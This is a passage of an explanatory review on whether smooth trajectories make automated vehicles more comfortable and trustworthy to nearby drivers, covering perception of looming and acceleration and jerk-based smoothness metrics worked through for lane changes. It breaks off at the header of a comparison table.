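# Trajectory smoothness as a predictor of comfort and trust in automated vehicles

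## What smoothness means and why it might matter to other drivers

An automated vehicle is a car in which software controls the steering, acceleration and braking for at least part of a trip. Some researchers have proposed that smooth movement makes other drivers more comfortable around such a car and more willing to trust it. For example, a car joining a motorway from a slip road may gain speed and cross into the lane ahead of another driver in one steady movement. Or it may edge towards the lane marking, drop back, brake, speed up again and only then cross. Both merges can end with the car in the same place at the same speed, but during the hesitant one the driver behind has to keep working out whether the car will pull in.

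Most drivers would prefer the steady merge, but not necessarily because it is smooth. The steady merge is also shorter, it may leave more room, and the driver behind can tell sooner what the car will do. Any of these differences could explain the preference, so "smooth" needs a narrower meaning than in everyday speech.

### Describing a car's motion

A car's path is the line it follows over the ground. Its trajectory is that path plus the time at which the car reaches each point, so it includes speed and every change of speed. Two cars can follow the same path but have different trajectories, for instance if one stops halfway.

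Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in metres per second squared (m/s²). It includes braking and changes of direction at constant speed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). If a driver brakes so that deceleration builds from zero to 3 m/s² over one second, the jerk is 3 m/s³. If the same deceleration builds in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15 m/s³, and the passengers' heads nod forward.

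Curvature measures how sharply a path bends. It equals one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the bend, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Curvature and speed together give the lateral acceleration, which is the sideways part:

lateral acceleration = speed² × curvature

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on the bend with a 500-metre radius, the lateral acceleration is 625 × 0.002, or 1.25 m/s², about an eighth of the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed on the same path reduces it to a quarter of that value.

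A smooth trajectory has no needless turns, corrections or sudden changes of acceleration. Smoothness in this sense is a property of the trajectory's shape, whereas gentleness means low peak acceleration and jerk. If a car changes lanes in three seconds instead of six, with every part of the movement compressed equally, the sideways movement keeps its shape, but its peak acceleration is four times as high and its peak jerk eight times as high. The faster lane change is just as smooth but much less gentle, so a driver who dislikes it may be objecting to the higher acceleration and jerk rather than the shape.

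### The claim and its sources

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) propose a framework for testing controllers, the software that chooses a vehicle's movements. They object that engineers usually judge a controller by collisions, speed profiles or computing time, often in simulations with no human driver. Their framework adds measures of how other drivers experience the automated vehicle when they are close enough to have to react to it. Smoothness is one of these measures.

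Scarì and colleagues define smoothness as covering the geometry of the trajectory and its speed and acceleration profiles. They argue that it is critical to how fluid and predictable a vehicle's movements appear, which in turn strongly affects the comfort of surrounding drivers. They also describe smoothness as a non-invasive measure. It requires only a record of how the vehicle moved, whereas many of the alternatives they list involve freezing a simulation to question the driver, tracking the driver's eyes and heart rate, or handing out questionnaires afterwards. If smoothness were a reliable indicator of comfort, researchers could estimate how comfortable drivers are in ordinary traffic without attaching anything to them or asking them questions.

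They suggest calculating three quantities. The first, path irregularity, measures unnecessary turning along a path. The second compares the vehicle's motion with minimum-jerk motion, which is the movement between two states in a given time that has the least total squared jerk. The third, topological complexity, measures how much the paths of several road users entangle. It fits oddly with the other two because it depends on what every road user does, so it describes an encounter more than one vehicle's trajectory.

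Scarì and colleagues give this claim as a reason for measuring smoothness in their framework, but the merging experiment in the same paper did not measure it. They cite two reviews of research on robots that move among pedestrians in support of the claim.

The older review, *Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Kruse, Pandey and colleagues, 2013), sorts the field into work on comfort, naturalness (the similarity between robots and humans in low-level patterns of behaviour) and sociability (adherence to cultural conventions). Kruse and colleagues place smoothness under naturalness, reasoning that human movement tends to be smooth, so a smooth robot moves more like a person and should be easier for people to interpret. They call the step from human-like movement to easier interpretation an assumption. They cite a single study of how people walk to support the statement that human motion is close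 to minimum jerk.

The comfort experiments they summarise deal mostly with distance, direction of approach and speed. In one, people standing still were uncomfortable when a robot approached at 1 metre per second but found half that speed acceptable. An experiment on how a robot can catch the attention of someone in conversation is more relevant to smoothness, since the robot approached either slowly or with quick, erratic movements. But speed and erratic motion changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

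Gao and Huang (2022), in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, make the link to comfort more directly. They collected 177 papers to find out how researchers evaluate robots among people, and they write that irregular paths and jittery movements can make nearby pedestrians uncomfortable. Their only reference for this is Fraichard (2007), *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, which tested no people and made no claim about discomfort. Fraichard argues that a robot can be sure of avoiding collisions only if it considers its own dynamics, the future movement of the objects around it, and an unlimited period of time ahead. He mentions oscillations once, as a fault of some navigation software. His closest comment on human reactions is a conjecture that robots in crowded public places had avoided collisions only because the people around them took care to.

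Gao and Huang also say that smoothness contributes to natural and safe navigation, citing several papers by Mavrogiannis and colleagues. One reports a laboratory experiment with 105 participants that compared three strategies for steering a robot. Such strategies differ in more than smoothness, so a preference for one would not show that smoothness caused it.

There was therefore little direct evidence for the claim when researchers began applying it to cars. It may still be right, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, preferably from roads, where speeds are higher than in a corridor and lanes, signals and priority rules already give drivers a good deal of information.

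### Comfort, perceived safety and trust

Comfort is how at ease and free from strain a person says they feel. Perceived safety is how safe a person says they feel, which can differ from the actual risk. Kruse and colleagues point out that a robot can frighten an observer while moving safely, or seem safe and still cause a collision. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the automated vehicle to behave as expected when they could be harmed if it does not. For example, a nearby driver shows trust by staying alongside an automated vehicle instead of dropping back to leave extra room.

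Comfort also depends on whether a person is riding in the car or driving near it. A passenger feels acceleration directly, through the seat and the balance organs of the inner ear. On the 500-metre bend described earlier, the passenger feels a push to one side, while the driver behind only sees the car turn. Nearby drivers can perceive another car's acceleration and jerk only through changes in its position, apparent size and angle, and some of those changes may be too small or brief to notice. Results about passengers may therefore suggest what nearby drivers would feel, but they cannot establish it.

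In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) restate the standard robotics distinction between predictable and legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a car has to change lanes to reach its exit. To a driver behind who knows this, the car is predictable if it moves over about where and how they expect. To a driver who does not know it, the car is legible if something in its motion, such as an early shift towards the lane marking, reveals the lane change. That shift may be unnecessary for the lane change itself, so making a car's motion more legible can make it less smooth.

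Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, use "predictability" to cover both ideas. They discuss the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and they care whether road users can anticipate a vehicle's behaviour before having to commit to a response. That is a sensible aim for a safety standard, but the narrower terms are more useful for studying smoothness, which could help with one and hinder the other.

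### The steps in the argument

With these definitions, the claim breaks down into five statements:

1. Nearby drivers can see that a smooth trajectory is smooth.
2. Smooth motion looks like human driving.
3. Motion that looks human is predictable.
4. Predictable motion makes nearby drivers comfortable.
5. Comfortable drivers come to trust the automated vehicle.

The argument does not need all five. Steady motion might be predictable because it is easy to extrapolate, whether or not it resembles human driving. Similarly, Shinde and colleagues' definition of predictability does not require an automated vehicle to imitate an average driver. Visibility is harder to do without, because if nearby drivers cannot tell a smooth trajectory from a slightly rougher one, the difference cannot affect how they feel.

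There is good evidence that people move smoothly when they walk. In *The formation of trajectories during goal-oriented locomotion in humans. II*, Pham, Hicheur and colleagues (2007) asked six people to walk through a doorway placed in 40 combinations of position and orientation. They recorded 709 usable walks and compared the average trajectory for each doorway with the predictions of four mathematical models. The model that minimised changes of position predicted paths that cut the corners badly, and the one that minimised acceleration predicted paths that were still too straight on the sharper curves. The minimum-jerk model, and a similar one that minimises the rate of change of jerk, predicted curves very like the real ones. But the experiment did not test how observers judge such movement, and driving with pedals and a wheel may produce quite different movement from walking.

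The claim that smooth motion is predictable has a counterexample in the literature it came from. Kruse and colleagues imagine a robot that leaves a queue on a smooth trajectory, keeps a considerate distance from everyone and goes to the front. Its motion is natural by their definition, but people may still resent it. The equivalent on the road is a car that smoothly passes a line of traffic waiting for an exit and merges at the front. The departures from expectation that Shinde and colleagues list include abrupt acceleration, inconsistent braking and failing to yield when the situation calls for it. The first two are failures of smoothness, but a car can fail to yield while moving smoothly.

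Some experimental evidence, again from people on foot, links predictability to comfort. *Comfortable Crossing Strategies for Robots* (2024) reports two experiments in which a person and a robot crossed paths. In the first, people had to deviate more when the robot accelerated, left a straight line or reached the crossing point earlier, and they found deviating less comfortable and more effortful. In the second, with a different robot, people were most comfortable when it either kept straight on or stopped. The paper concludes that comfort depended more on how predictable the robot was than on its distance. A robot that stops has changed its speed as much as it can, but it has also made clear that the person may go first, which may be what people liked.

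People's movements can differ from what they report feeling, so anyone inferring comfort from recorded motion alone has to allow for a mismatch. Goyal and colleagues ran two studies, each with 45 people who repeatedly met a robot head-on in a hallway. In the first, people walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, and they rated it as more competent and less demanding. In the second, which included distracted walkers, legible motion still supported smooth walking but did not consistently improve the ratings.

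The link between smoothness and trust is the least certain. Scarì and colleagues set aside trust in technology for most merging because drivers do not know whether a human or a computer is driving the other car. Such drivers can still come to rely on that car for the few seconds of the merge, but they have no reason to form an opinion of automated vehicles in general. Even when a driver can recognise an automated vehicle, its smooth motion is not evidence that it has detected everyone around it, so a driver who trusts it for its smoothness may be trusting it for the wrong reason.

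## What a nearby driver can see of a car's motion

Nearby drivers cannot feel another car's acceleration or jerk, so they have to judge its motion by sight. They can see its image grow or shrink, shift sideways and turn, and they can see its lights.

### Closing speed and the growing image

As a driver closes in on the car ahead, its image takes up a larger angle in the field of view. Psychologists call this growth looming, and *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes it as apparently the main signal that alerts human drivers to a collision. Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, give the geometry for a car seen from directly behind:

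image size = 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance))

rate of growth ≈ width × closing speed ÷ distance²

Closing speed is the difference between the two cars' speeds, and the angles are in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The second formula leaves out a small correction that matters only at very short range. The growth rate of a car's image depends on the inverse square of its distance, so the image of a car twice as far away grows a quarter as fast. The shrinking stretch of road between the cars is another cue, but it changes slowly. At a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second, a 30-metre gap takes two seconds to shrink by a tenth.

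Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996), in *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, asked four groups of people to rate closing speeds as ratios of one another. Participants could do this only when the other vehicle's image grew faster than about 0.003 radians per second. This threshold depended heavily on how comfortable they were with ratios, and engineering students gave more accurate ratings than the general public. The threshold therefore applies to rating a closing speed, and people may notice that a car is getting nearer before they can say how fast.

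Researchers who reconstruct crashes have estimated a threshold about ten times higher. Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014), in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity*, compared the two figures and recommended the lower one as the true limit of perception. A driver who crashed may have been looking elsewhere, which would make the limit seem higher than it is.

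People may not have a fixed threshold. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, had 22 people watch a photograph of the back of a car and press a key as soon as it began to grow. The growth matched a car 20 or 40 metres ahead, braking at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s² without brake lights. Average response times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds across the four conditions. People responded at lower rates of growth when the growth built up slowly, whereas with a fixed threshold they would have responded at the same rate each time. The longest average presumably came from the more distant car with the weaker braking. After 2.4 seconds, the image of that car is growing at about 0.001 radians per second, a third of Hoffmann and Mortimer's figure.

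Markkula and colleagues conclude that people accumulate evidence of growth over time and respond when the total is large enough, so weak growth over a long period can have the same effect as strong growth over a short one. Their accumulation model fitted the responses better than a threshold model for all but one participant, and combining accumulation with a threshold did not improve the fit. However, the model of human drivers in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) needed a looming threshold to reproduce their braking times behind another vehicle. The figure of 0.003 radians per second is still useful for rough calculations, though not every driver will respond at exactly that point.

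### Hard and gentle braking compared

The image of a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres ahead grows at a rate of 1.8 × closing speed ÷ 30², or 0.002 radians per second for each metre per second of closing speed. The closing speed must therefore be 1.5 metres per second for the growth to reach the threshold of 0.003 radians per second. At 60 metres it must be 6 metres per second, and at 15 metres less than 0.4 metres per second is enough.

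Suppose the car ahead has broken brake lights and brakes while the driver behind keeps a constant speed. The table compares a hard stop with a gentler one.

| | Braking at 3 m/s² at once | Braking that builds at 1 m/s³ to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the image grows at 0.003 radians per second | 0.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Gap at that moment | 29.6 m | 29.0 m |
| Time left before contact | 4.0 s | 6.3 s |

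The driver notices the gentler stop 1.4 seconds later than the harder one but has 2.3 more seconds to respond. When the driver notices each stop, the two look almost the same, because the car's image is growing at the same rate and the gap is nearly the same. The driver can see the difference only afterwards, as the image of the harder-braking car grows faster.

These times are calculated from the geometry and an assumed threshold, not measured. If drivers accumulate evidence over time instead of reacting at a fixed threshold, they would notice the gentler stop somewhat earlier than the table shows, because its slowly growing visual signal has more time to add up.

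### Brake lights and indicators

Working brake lights would reveal both stops almost as soon as they began. The driver behind would then have about 4.5 seconds before contact in the hard stop and 8.2 seconds in the gentle one, so the gentle stop would no longer be noticed late. Wang, Zhang and Kalasapudi (2025), in *The Effect of Rear-Lighting System Design on Preventing Rear-End Collisions*, call brake lights the primary signal of deceleration. But the lights do not show how hard a car is braking, as Xue and colleagues point out, and a car that slows by easing off the power may not light them at all, so the driver behind still needs looming to judge how sharply the car is slowing.

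Xue and colleagues studied how drivers combine looming and brake lights. In a driving simulator, 46 people followed a car that braked nine times, at 2, 4 or 6 m/s². The model that best fitted their braking times accumulated evidence from looming and, in about 78% of cases, from the brake lights as well. When looming was weakest, however, a model without the lights seemed to fit slightly better, and Xue and colleagues suggest that drivers may react less to the lights of a more distant car. Because the lights worked in every trial, their contribution was estimated from the models, not measured directly by comparison with trials in which they were off.

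*Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) reviews experiments in which stronger looming led drivers to brake harder. It suggests that looming matters most in urgent situations and closing speed in routine following.

Indicators can signal a lane change before the car has moved sideways, but some drivers switch them on only after they have begun to move over.

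### Sideways movement, heading and tilt

Sideways movement is much easier to see than closing speed. If a car 30 metres ahead drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it moves across the observer's view at about 0.017 radians per second (0.5 ÷ 30). If the gap closed at the same speed, the car's image would grow at only 0.001 radians per second. The ratio between these rates is the distance divided by the car's width, here about 17. The threshold for detecting image growth does not apply to sideways movement. The observer's own car also wanders in its lane, but lane markings help by showing how far the other car has moved relative to the road.

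Other drivers can also use the car's heading angle, the angle between the way it points and the lane, as a cue. For small angles, this is roughly the sideways speed divided by the forward speed, in radians. A car moving sideways at 1 metre per second points about 2 degrees off the lane direction at 90 km/h but about 11 degrees off at 18 km/h, so heading should be a more useful cue in slow traffic.

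*The PREVENTION Challenge* (Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people recognise lane changes on real roads. In the study, 72 people watched clips filmed from a car around Madrid, with one vehicle outlined in red, and were asked to press a key when that vehicle was about to change lanes. Each person saw ten clips of a change to the left, ten of a change to the right and ten with no lane change. On average, people responded 1.2 seconds after the lane change began, counting from the vehicle's first use of its indicator or first change in path. This was 1.7 seconds before the middle of its rear reached the lane boundary.

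This delay includes the time needed to press the key, but the viewers had no driving to do and knew which car to watch. Most still could not anticipate the lane changes, even though about five in six lane changes in the pool of clips involved an indicator. Viewers averaged 0.6 errors for each direction of lane change and 1.85 for clips without a lane change, where the usual cause was a vehicle moving slightly within its lane. Quintanar and colleagues also observed that angled front wheels and indicators made people's judgments more reliable, but they did not measure this effect.

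A car's body also pitches forward under braking and rolls outwards in a bend. Both movements depend on acceleration, so they could in principle reveal it before the car's speed has changed much. But they are small. If braking tips a car by one degree, its rear rises by about 2 centimetres, little more than a hundredth of the car's width. It is uncertain how much drivers use this cue.

### Why acceleration and jerk are hard to see

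People are better at telling two steady speeds apart than at noticing that a single speed is changing. Mueller and Timney (2016), in *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, cite earlier experiments in which people could distinguish speeds that differed by only 4 to 7%. In their own experiment, seven people watched pairs of moving dot patterns for three quarters of a second each and picked the one that was changing speed. For people to be right three times out of four, the speed had to change by about 40% of its average when the dots moved sideways, and by between a quarter and a third when they streamed outwards or inwards.

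The usual explanation is that cells in the brain's motion-processing areas respond to particular speeds and directions, but researchers have not found cells tuned to acceleration itself. According to *Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity*, people detect acceleration by comparing average speeds over short, successive periods. Acceleration is therefore hard to detect when speed changes little from one period to the next.

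Researchers still disagree about how people perceive acceleration. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012) study how people run to catch a ball. In *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, they argue from their own experiment that people do not judge acceleration by the change in speed relative to the average speed. In *Sensitivity to Acceleration in the Human Early Visual System*, Nakayama and Motoyoshi (2017) showed people moving stripes whose speed rose and fell at rates from 0.25 to 8 cycles per second. When the stripes appeared in a narrow window, which made them hard to follow, people were most sensitive to fluctuations of about one cycle per second. This suggests that the visual system is somewhat sensitive to acceleration, and a car that repeatedly speeds up and slows down might stand out more than one that changes speed once.

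A further difficulty is that an approaching car's image grows faster and faster even at constant speed, so growth that speeds up does not show that the car has accelerated. In *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth*, Lee, Ales and Harris (2019) describe this problem and test whether people detect speed changes better when the image grows in this natural way. The nine participants did not, and they were poor at the task with or without natural image growth.

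Jerk should be even harder to see than acceleration, because an observer who detects acceleration by comparing two speeds would need at least three speeds to detect a change in acceleration. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured a threshold for jerk. The dots in Mueller and Timney's experiment moved at about 10 degrees per second, far faster than most movements a following driver sees, so the percentages from that experiment may not apply exactly to cars.

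Drivers can still see how jerk affects speed. Suppose the car 30 metres ahead again brakes at 3 m/s² without lights, with the braking building up over either 0.2 seconds or 1 second, the two levels of jerk compared earlier. The driver behind would reach the looming threshold after about 0.6 seconds with the faster build-up and 1.0 second with the slower one. After that, the closing speed is 1.2 metres per second higher with the faster build-up. The driver behind can see this earlier and faster approach, but other changes in braking could also produce it.

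### Predicting where a car will go

To merge or change lanes, a driver has to judge where another car will be a few seconds later. The simplest method is to assume that the car will keep its present speed and direction. Kreyenmeier, Kämmer and colleagues (2022), in *Humans Can Track But Fail to Predict Accelerating Objects*, found that people do much the same with a disc on a screen. Sixteen people watched the disc speed up, slow down or move steadily before it passed behind a bar, then pointed to where it would reappear at the moment they expected it. Their eyes followed the changing speed accurately while the disc was visible. But the timing of their pointing best fitted the disc's last visible speed, as if it had stopped accelerating once it was hidden.

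People make the same error with vehicles. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023) placed 20 people as pedestrians in a virtual street and asked them to judge when an approaching car would reach them. People relied on the car's distance and speed, so they expected an accelerating car to arrive later than it would have. Telling them the size of their error after each attempt did not teach them to account properly for acceleration. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation*, a simple signal that a car was accelerating reduced the error. Brake lights are a similar on-off signal for slowing down, so they may also help following drivers.

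The error can be large for a driver behind a braking car. In the hard stop described above, the gap is 29.6 metres and the closing speed is 1.5 metres per second when the image reaches the threshold. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives 20 seconds until contact, but the actual time is 4 seconds. Drivers avoid most such errors by continuing to look and revising their estimate, and ignoring acceleration causes little error over very short periods. Adults seem to predict moving objects about 200 milliseconds ahead, according to *Tracking of unpredictable moving stimuli by pigeons*, and in that time braking at 3 m/s² leaves a car only 6 centimetres behind where it would have been at constant speed.

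Extrapolating from a car's current velocity gives the wrong position if the car is accelerating, even when its trajectory is smooth. During a steady change of speed, the error always has the same direction, and each new look brings the estimate closer. A nearby driver loses that advantage when the car repeatedly corrects its course. Suppose a car half a metre from the lane marking drifts towards it at half a metre per second. Extrapolation puts the car on the marking after one second. If it turns back halfway through that second and drifts away at the same speed, it ends up where it started. A driver who extrapolates again will conclude that the car is staying in its lane, which will also be wrong if it turns towards the marking once more.

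None of these experiments showed people a car that kept correcting itself in this way. The closest evidence is the false alarms that Quintanar and colleagues recorded when vehicles moved slightly within their lane.

Some corrections will also be too small to see. If the car 30 metres ahead varies its speed by half a metre per second either way, its image never grows faster than about 0.001 radians per second, which few drivers would notice before the speed changed again. At 10 metres the same variation produces 0.009 radians per second, three times Hoffmann and Mortimer's threshold. Following drivers should therefore be bothered by unsteady speed mainly in dense traffic, though they should be able to see unsteady steering from much farther away.

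## How smoothness is calculated for a lane change

A lane change is convenient for calculating smoothness because it has a beginning, an end and a known sideways distance, about 3.5 metres on a motorway. The calculation should use only the sideways movement, because a lane change barely affects the car's overall speed. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) also moves sideways at 1 metre per second, its overall speed rises by only 0.02 metres per second.

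### Minimum-jerk motion

The usual standard for smooth movement comes from research on arms. In 1985, Flash and Hogan proposed that a reaching hand follows the trajectory with the least squared jerk, an idea that Duarte explains in *The minimum jerk hypothesis*. For a car whose sideways position is y, in a lane change lasting from time 0 to time T, the quantity to minimise is:

total squared jerk = ∫ (d³y/dt³)² dt

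Squaring makes jerk to the left and jerk to the right count alike, and gives extra weight to the sharpest moments.

If a trajectory has the lowest possible total squared jerk, no tiny change to its shape can reduce that total. The calculus of variations shows that this is true only if the sixth derivative of position is zero throughout, so position must be a polynomial in time of at most the fifth degree. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, and a lane change supplies six conditions to determine them: the position at each end, and zero sideways speed and acceleration at each end.

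Let D be the sideways distance and s = t/T the fraction of the time that has passed. The conditions at the start leave only y = D(as³ + bs⁴ + cs⁵). The conditions at the end require a + b + c = 1, 3a + 4b + 5c = 0 and 6a + 12b + 20c = 0, which gives:

y = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Differentiating this once, twice and three times gives the rest of the motion:

sideways speed = (D/T) × 30s²(1 − s)²

sideways acceleration = (D/T²) × 60s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)

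jerk = (D/T³) × 60(1 − 6s + 6s²)

The sideways speed rises to a single peak of 1.875D/T halfway through. Acceleration peaks at 5.77D/T² about a fifth of the way through, and again in the opposite direction about a fifth from the end. Jerk is highest at the very start and the very end, at 60D/T³. For a 3.5-metre lane change:

| Duration | Peak sideways speed | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak jerk |
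|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3.28 m/s | 5.05 m/s² | 26.3 m/s³ |
| 4 s | 1.64 m/s | 1.26 m/s² | 3.3 m/s³ |
| 6 s | 1.09 m/s | 0.56 m/s² | 0.97 m/s³ |

The four-second lane change produces about the same sideways acceleration as the 500-metre bend at 90 km/h. The two-second one reaches half the acceleration of gravity, which would alarm most passengers. Yet all three lane changes follow the same curve, stretched or compressed in time.

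### Peak jerk and mean squared jerk

Peak jerk is the simplest measure to calculate. It is useful for judging gentleness, but it depends on a movement's distance and duration as well as its shape. Shadmehr and Wise, in *Supplementary documents for “Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing”*, use the same polynomial for a hand that moves 10 centimetres in half a second. The formula above gives this ordinary reach a peak jerk of 48 m/s³, nearly twice that of the two-second lane change.

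Peak jerk and total squared jerk can also rank lane changes differently when distance (D) and duration (T) are fixed. A car that switches abruptly between constant positive and constant negative jerk can change lanes with a peak jerk of 32D/T³, about half that of minimum-jerk motion, but its total squared jerk is 42% higher because the jerk stays at its peak magnitude throughout.

Mean squared jerk takes the whole movement into account:

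mean squared jerk = (1/T) × ∫ (d³y/dt³)² dt

Mean squared jerk is measured in m²/s⁶. For a minimum-jerk movement over distance D in time T, it equals 720D²/T⁶, so halving the duration multiplies it by 64. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses it to score how natural a robot's movement is, assuming that people move with nearly minimum jerk. But a robot can get a more natural score simply by taking longer to cover the same distance.

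### Dimensionless jerk

Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015), in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, define smoothness as the absence of interruptions, whatever the size and duration of the movement. By that definition, a valid measure must give the same score to a movement and to a larger or faster copy of it. Dimensionless jerk does so by cancelling out the units:

dimensionless jerk = (T³ ÷ peak speed²) × ∫ (d³y/dt³)² dt

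For minimum-jerk motion, the integral is 720D²/T⁵ and the peak speed is 1.875D/T. D and T cancel in the score, leaving 720 ÷ 1.875², or about 205. The lane changes lasting 2, 4 and 6 seconds are therefore equally smooth by this measure, although peak jerk is 27 times as high in the 2-second change as in the 6-second one.

Balasubramanian and colleagues print T⁵ in this formula, but with peak speed in the denominator, the units cancel only with T³. T⁵ is correct in the version that divides by the square of the distance, which gives every minimum-jerk movement a score of 720. Anyone comparing scores from different studies has to check which version each study used.

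Dimensionless jerk can run into the thousands for interrupted movements and changes little, relative to that range, among fairly smooth ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend its natural logarithm over the raw value, with a minus sign so that higher scores mean smoother movement:

log dimensionless jerk = −ln(dimensionless jerk)

A minimum-jerk lane change scores −5.3, compared with about −6 for healthy people reaching for a target. The measure's main weakness is its sensitivity to noise in the recorded positions.

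### A lane change with a pause

Suppose a car takes six seconds to change lanes. It moves 1.75 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds, straddles the lane marking for one second, then moves the remaining 1.75 metres in another 2.5 seconds. Both sideways movements are minimum-jerk movements.

The hesitant car's peak sideways acceleration is 1.62 m/s² and its peak jerk is 6.7 m/s³, both much lower than in the smooth two-second lane change. Its mean squared jerk is also lower, at 7.5 m²/s⁶ against 138. By any of these three measures, the hesitant car's movement appears smoother. But its dimensionless jerk is about 5,660, nearly 28 times that of the smooth lane changes, and its log score is −8.6.

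Most of that difference comes from the stop itself. If the car stopped only for an instant between the two halves, its dimensionless jerk would be 16 times the minimum-jerk value. The one-second pause raises it further because the formula includes the cube of the total duration.

The hesitant lane change also shows why smoothness is hard to test in isolation. For a given distance and duration, minimum-jerk motion has the least total squared jerk, so an experimenter can make the hesitant version as gentle only by giving it more time. With a one-second pause, it would need about 7.3 seconds in total to match the peak jerk of the smooth four-second lane change. If drivers then preferred the smooth version, the reason might be that it was shorter.

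### Spectral arc length

Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend another measure, spectral arc length, because noise affects it less. It starts with a Fourier transform, which breaks down the record of sideways speed into oscillations of different frequencies. Plotting the strength of each oscillation against its frequency gives a curve called a spectrum. When speed rises and falls once, the spectrum mostly just falls away. When the car pauses, the spectrum dips and rises repeatedly, which makes the curve longer. The measure is the length of that curve with a minus sign:

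spectral arc length = −∫ √[(1/ωc)² + (dV/dω)²] dω, from ω = 0 to ωc

Here ω is frequency, and V is the strength at that frequency divided by the strength at zero frequency. The cut-off ωc is the frequency above which V stays below a chosen threshold, capped at a fixed maximum. An earlier version had a fixed cut-off of 20 hertz, so its scores changed with the duration of the movement, and the adjustable cut-off corrected this.

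The score has no unit. With a threshold of 5%, a minimum-jerk lane change of any of the three durations scores about −1.4, and the hesitant one scores about −3.1. Healthy reaching movements score about −1.6. The score depends somewhat on the threshold, and it is harder to interpret than jerk because it does not show when the interruption happened or how strong the acceleration was.

Dimensionless jerk also depends more than spectral arc length on where the analyst marks the start and end of the lane change. If the recording of the four-second lane change includes an extra second of straight driving at each end, dimensionless jerk rises from 205 to 691. Spectral arc length stays the same, because stretches with no sideways speed do not change the strength of any oscillation.

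Neither measure suits a whole journey. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the example of someone moving back and forth between two targets 20 times instead of 10. Each movement is equally smooth, but the longer series gets a worse score if the analyst treats it as one movement. They advise scoring each movement separately and averaging the results. They also warn against comparing different tasks, since some require interruptions. A car may have to pause a lane change because the gap beside it has closed, and its low score would then reflect the traffic as well as how well the car was controlled.

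These measures also ignore the order of events. A lane change that starts abruptly and finishes slowly gets the same score for peak jerk, squared jerk and spectral arc length as one that starts slowly and finishes abruptly. The abrupt start may give the driver behind earlier notice of the lane change.

### Heading and path irregularity

Other measures are based on how much a vehicle turns. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, a set of tests for robots moving among people, measure smoothness by cumulative heading change:

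cumulative heading change = sum of |change in heading| along the path

The score is in radians, and lower scores are meant to indicate smoother movement. In a smooth lane change, the car turns towards the new lane and then turns back by the same angle. Its total turning is therefore about twice the ratio of its peak sideways speed to its forward speed. At 90 km/h, this is 0.09 radians for the smooth six-second lane change and 0.21 for the hesitant one, which turns towards the new lane twice. But the smooth two-second lane change scores 0.26, worse than the hesitant one, because a quick lane change needs a larger angle. At 18 km/h, all these values would be about five times as high.

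Path irregularity is an attempt to count only unnecessary turning. Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SocNavBench*, a simulator for testing robots among recorded pedestrians, define it as:

path irregularity = average of |heading − direction to the goal|

The unit is again the radian. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) instead divide by path length and report radians per metre, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

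Both versions treat a straight line to the goal as the ideal path, which is reasonable in an open hall but not on a road that bends. Suppose a car keeps perfectly to its lane for 150 metres around a bend with a radius of 500 metres. At the start, the straight line to its goal cuts across the inside of the bend at an angle of 0.15 radians to the lane. The angle shrinks steadily as the car approaches the goal and averages 0.075 radians. A smooth six-second lane change over 150 metres of straight road scores only 0.013, so by this measure the car that stayed in its lane moved more than five times as irregularly as the one that changed lanes.

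Measuring heading against the direction of the lane at each point corrects this, so the car in the bend scores zero. But this measure cannot distinguish the smooth six-second lane change from the hesitant one. The average angle to the lane is approximately the total sideways distance divided by the distance travelled along the road, regardless of how the sideways movement is timed. Both lane changes cover 3.5 metres sideways and 150 metres forwards, so both score 0.023 radians. The score rises only if the car moves back towards its original lane. If it drifts 1 metre towards the new lane, returns and then changes lanes, it covers 5.5 metres sideways and scores 0.037 radians over the same stretch of road.

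Scarì and colleagues suggest calculating path irregularity by comparing the trajectory with an ideal path. For a lane change, the ideal path could be a minimum-jerk movement of the same duration, measured relative to the lane. The hesitant car turns 2.4 times as much as it would on this path, so its pause would show up in the comparison.

The following table compares the four lane changes. The angles assume a forward speed of 90 km/h.

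| | Smooth, 2 s | Smooth, 4 s | Smooth, 6 s | Hesitant, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
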